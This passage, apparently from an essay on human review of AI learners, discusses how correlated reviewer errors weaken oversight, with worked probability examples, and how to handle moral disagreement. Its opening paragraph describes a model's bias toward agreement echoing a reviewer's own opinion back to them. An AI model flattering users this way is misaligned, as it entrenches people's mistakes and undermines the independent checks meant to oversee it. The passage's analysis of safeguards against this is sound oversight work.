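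A reviewer can also influence the model's answers. If the model has the bias towards agreement that Shapira and colleagues studied, a reviewer who consults it may hear their own opinion repeated and become more confident in it. This would make a mistaken reviewer harder to correct, even though it would not make them more like the model.

Even moderate influence would weaken the check considerably. Suppose that a learner has given a wrong answer and that a reviewer working alone would make the same mistake 20% of the time. If the reviewer adopts the learner's view 30% of the time and otherwise judges independently, the chance that both are wrong is

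0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

The reviewer now catches 56% of the learner's errors instead of 80%. A larger panel might not solve the problem. Twelve reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 5.7 independent votes by the formula Kohli used for AI judges. If shared use of one chatbot raised the correlation to 0.3, they would be equivalent to only 2.8. The operator would also see fewer disagreements between people and learners, and might conclude that the learners had improved.

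The simplest safeguard is to have reviewers write down their own judgment before they see any learner's answer, as the most successful AI testers in Sion and April's study did. An operator could also keep a set of human judgments from before a model's release and check whether later reviewers move towards the model's answers. If they do, the reviewers' answers and the model's no longer count as separate evidence, though the influence may not be harmful, since the model may have persuaded people with good arguments.

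### If the learners have no single answer to find

Value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Joseph Raz would question the aim of getting the learners to agree, since careful learners may rank liberty and safety differently without either being mistaken. On this view, full agreement might even be a warning sign, because learners from different moral traditions could have reached it by learning from the same modern texts.

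OpenAI has a related but more practical concern that if its models decided which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This concern is about who should decide, and it doesn't imply that moral questions have no right answers. But it supports a similar response to disagreement, returning the choice to the people it affects instead of looking for a fault in one of the learners.

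The parallel design is still useful under this position, but it can do less. A learner that relies on a false claim about heredity is mistaken whether or not values have a common scale. The reviewer therefore has to separate disputes about facts and reasoning, which may have correct answers, from disputes that remain when the learners accept the same facts and understand one another's reasons.

Many public decisions still require a single answer to those remaining disputes. Bishop gives the example of two trains approaching the same junction, where the signals can safely stop either train and let the other pass, but every part of the system has to make the same choice. Similarly, a care home can't both lock a door and leave it open. Residents, relatives and staff could choose the policy by a procedure they all accept as fair. The operator could then record the result as a choice between defensible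 options, so that no learner is trained to treat the rejected option as an error.
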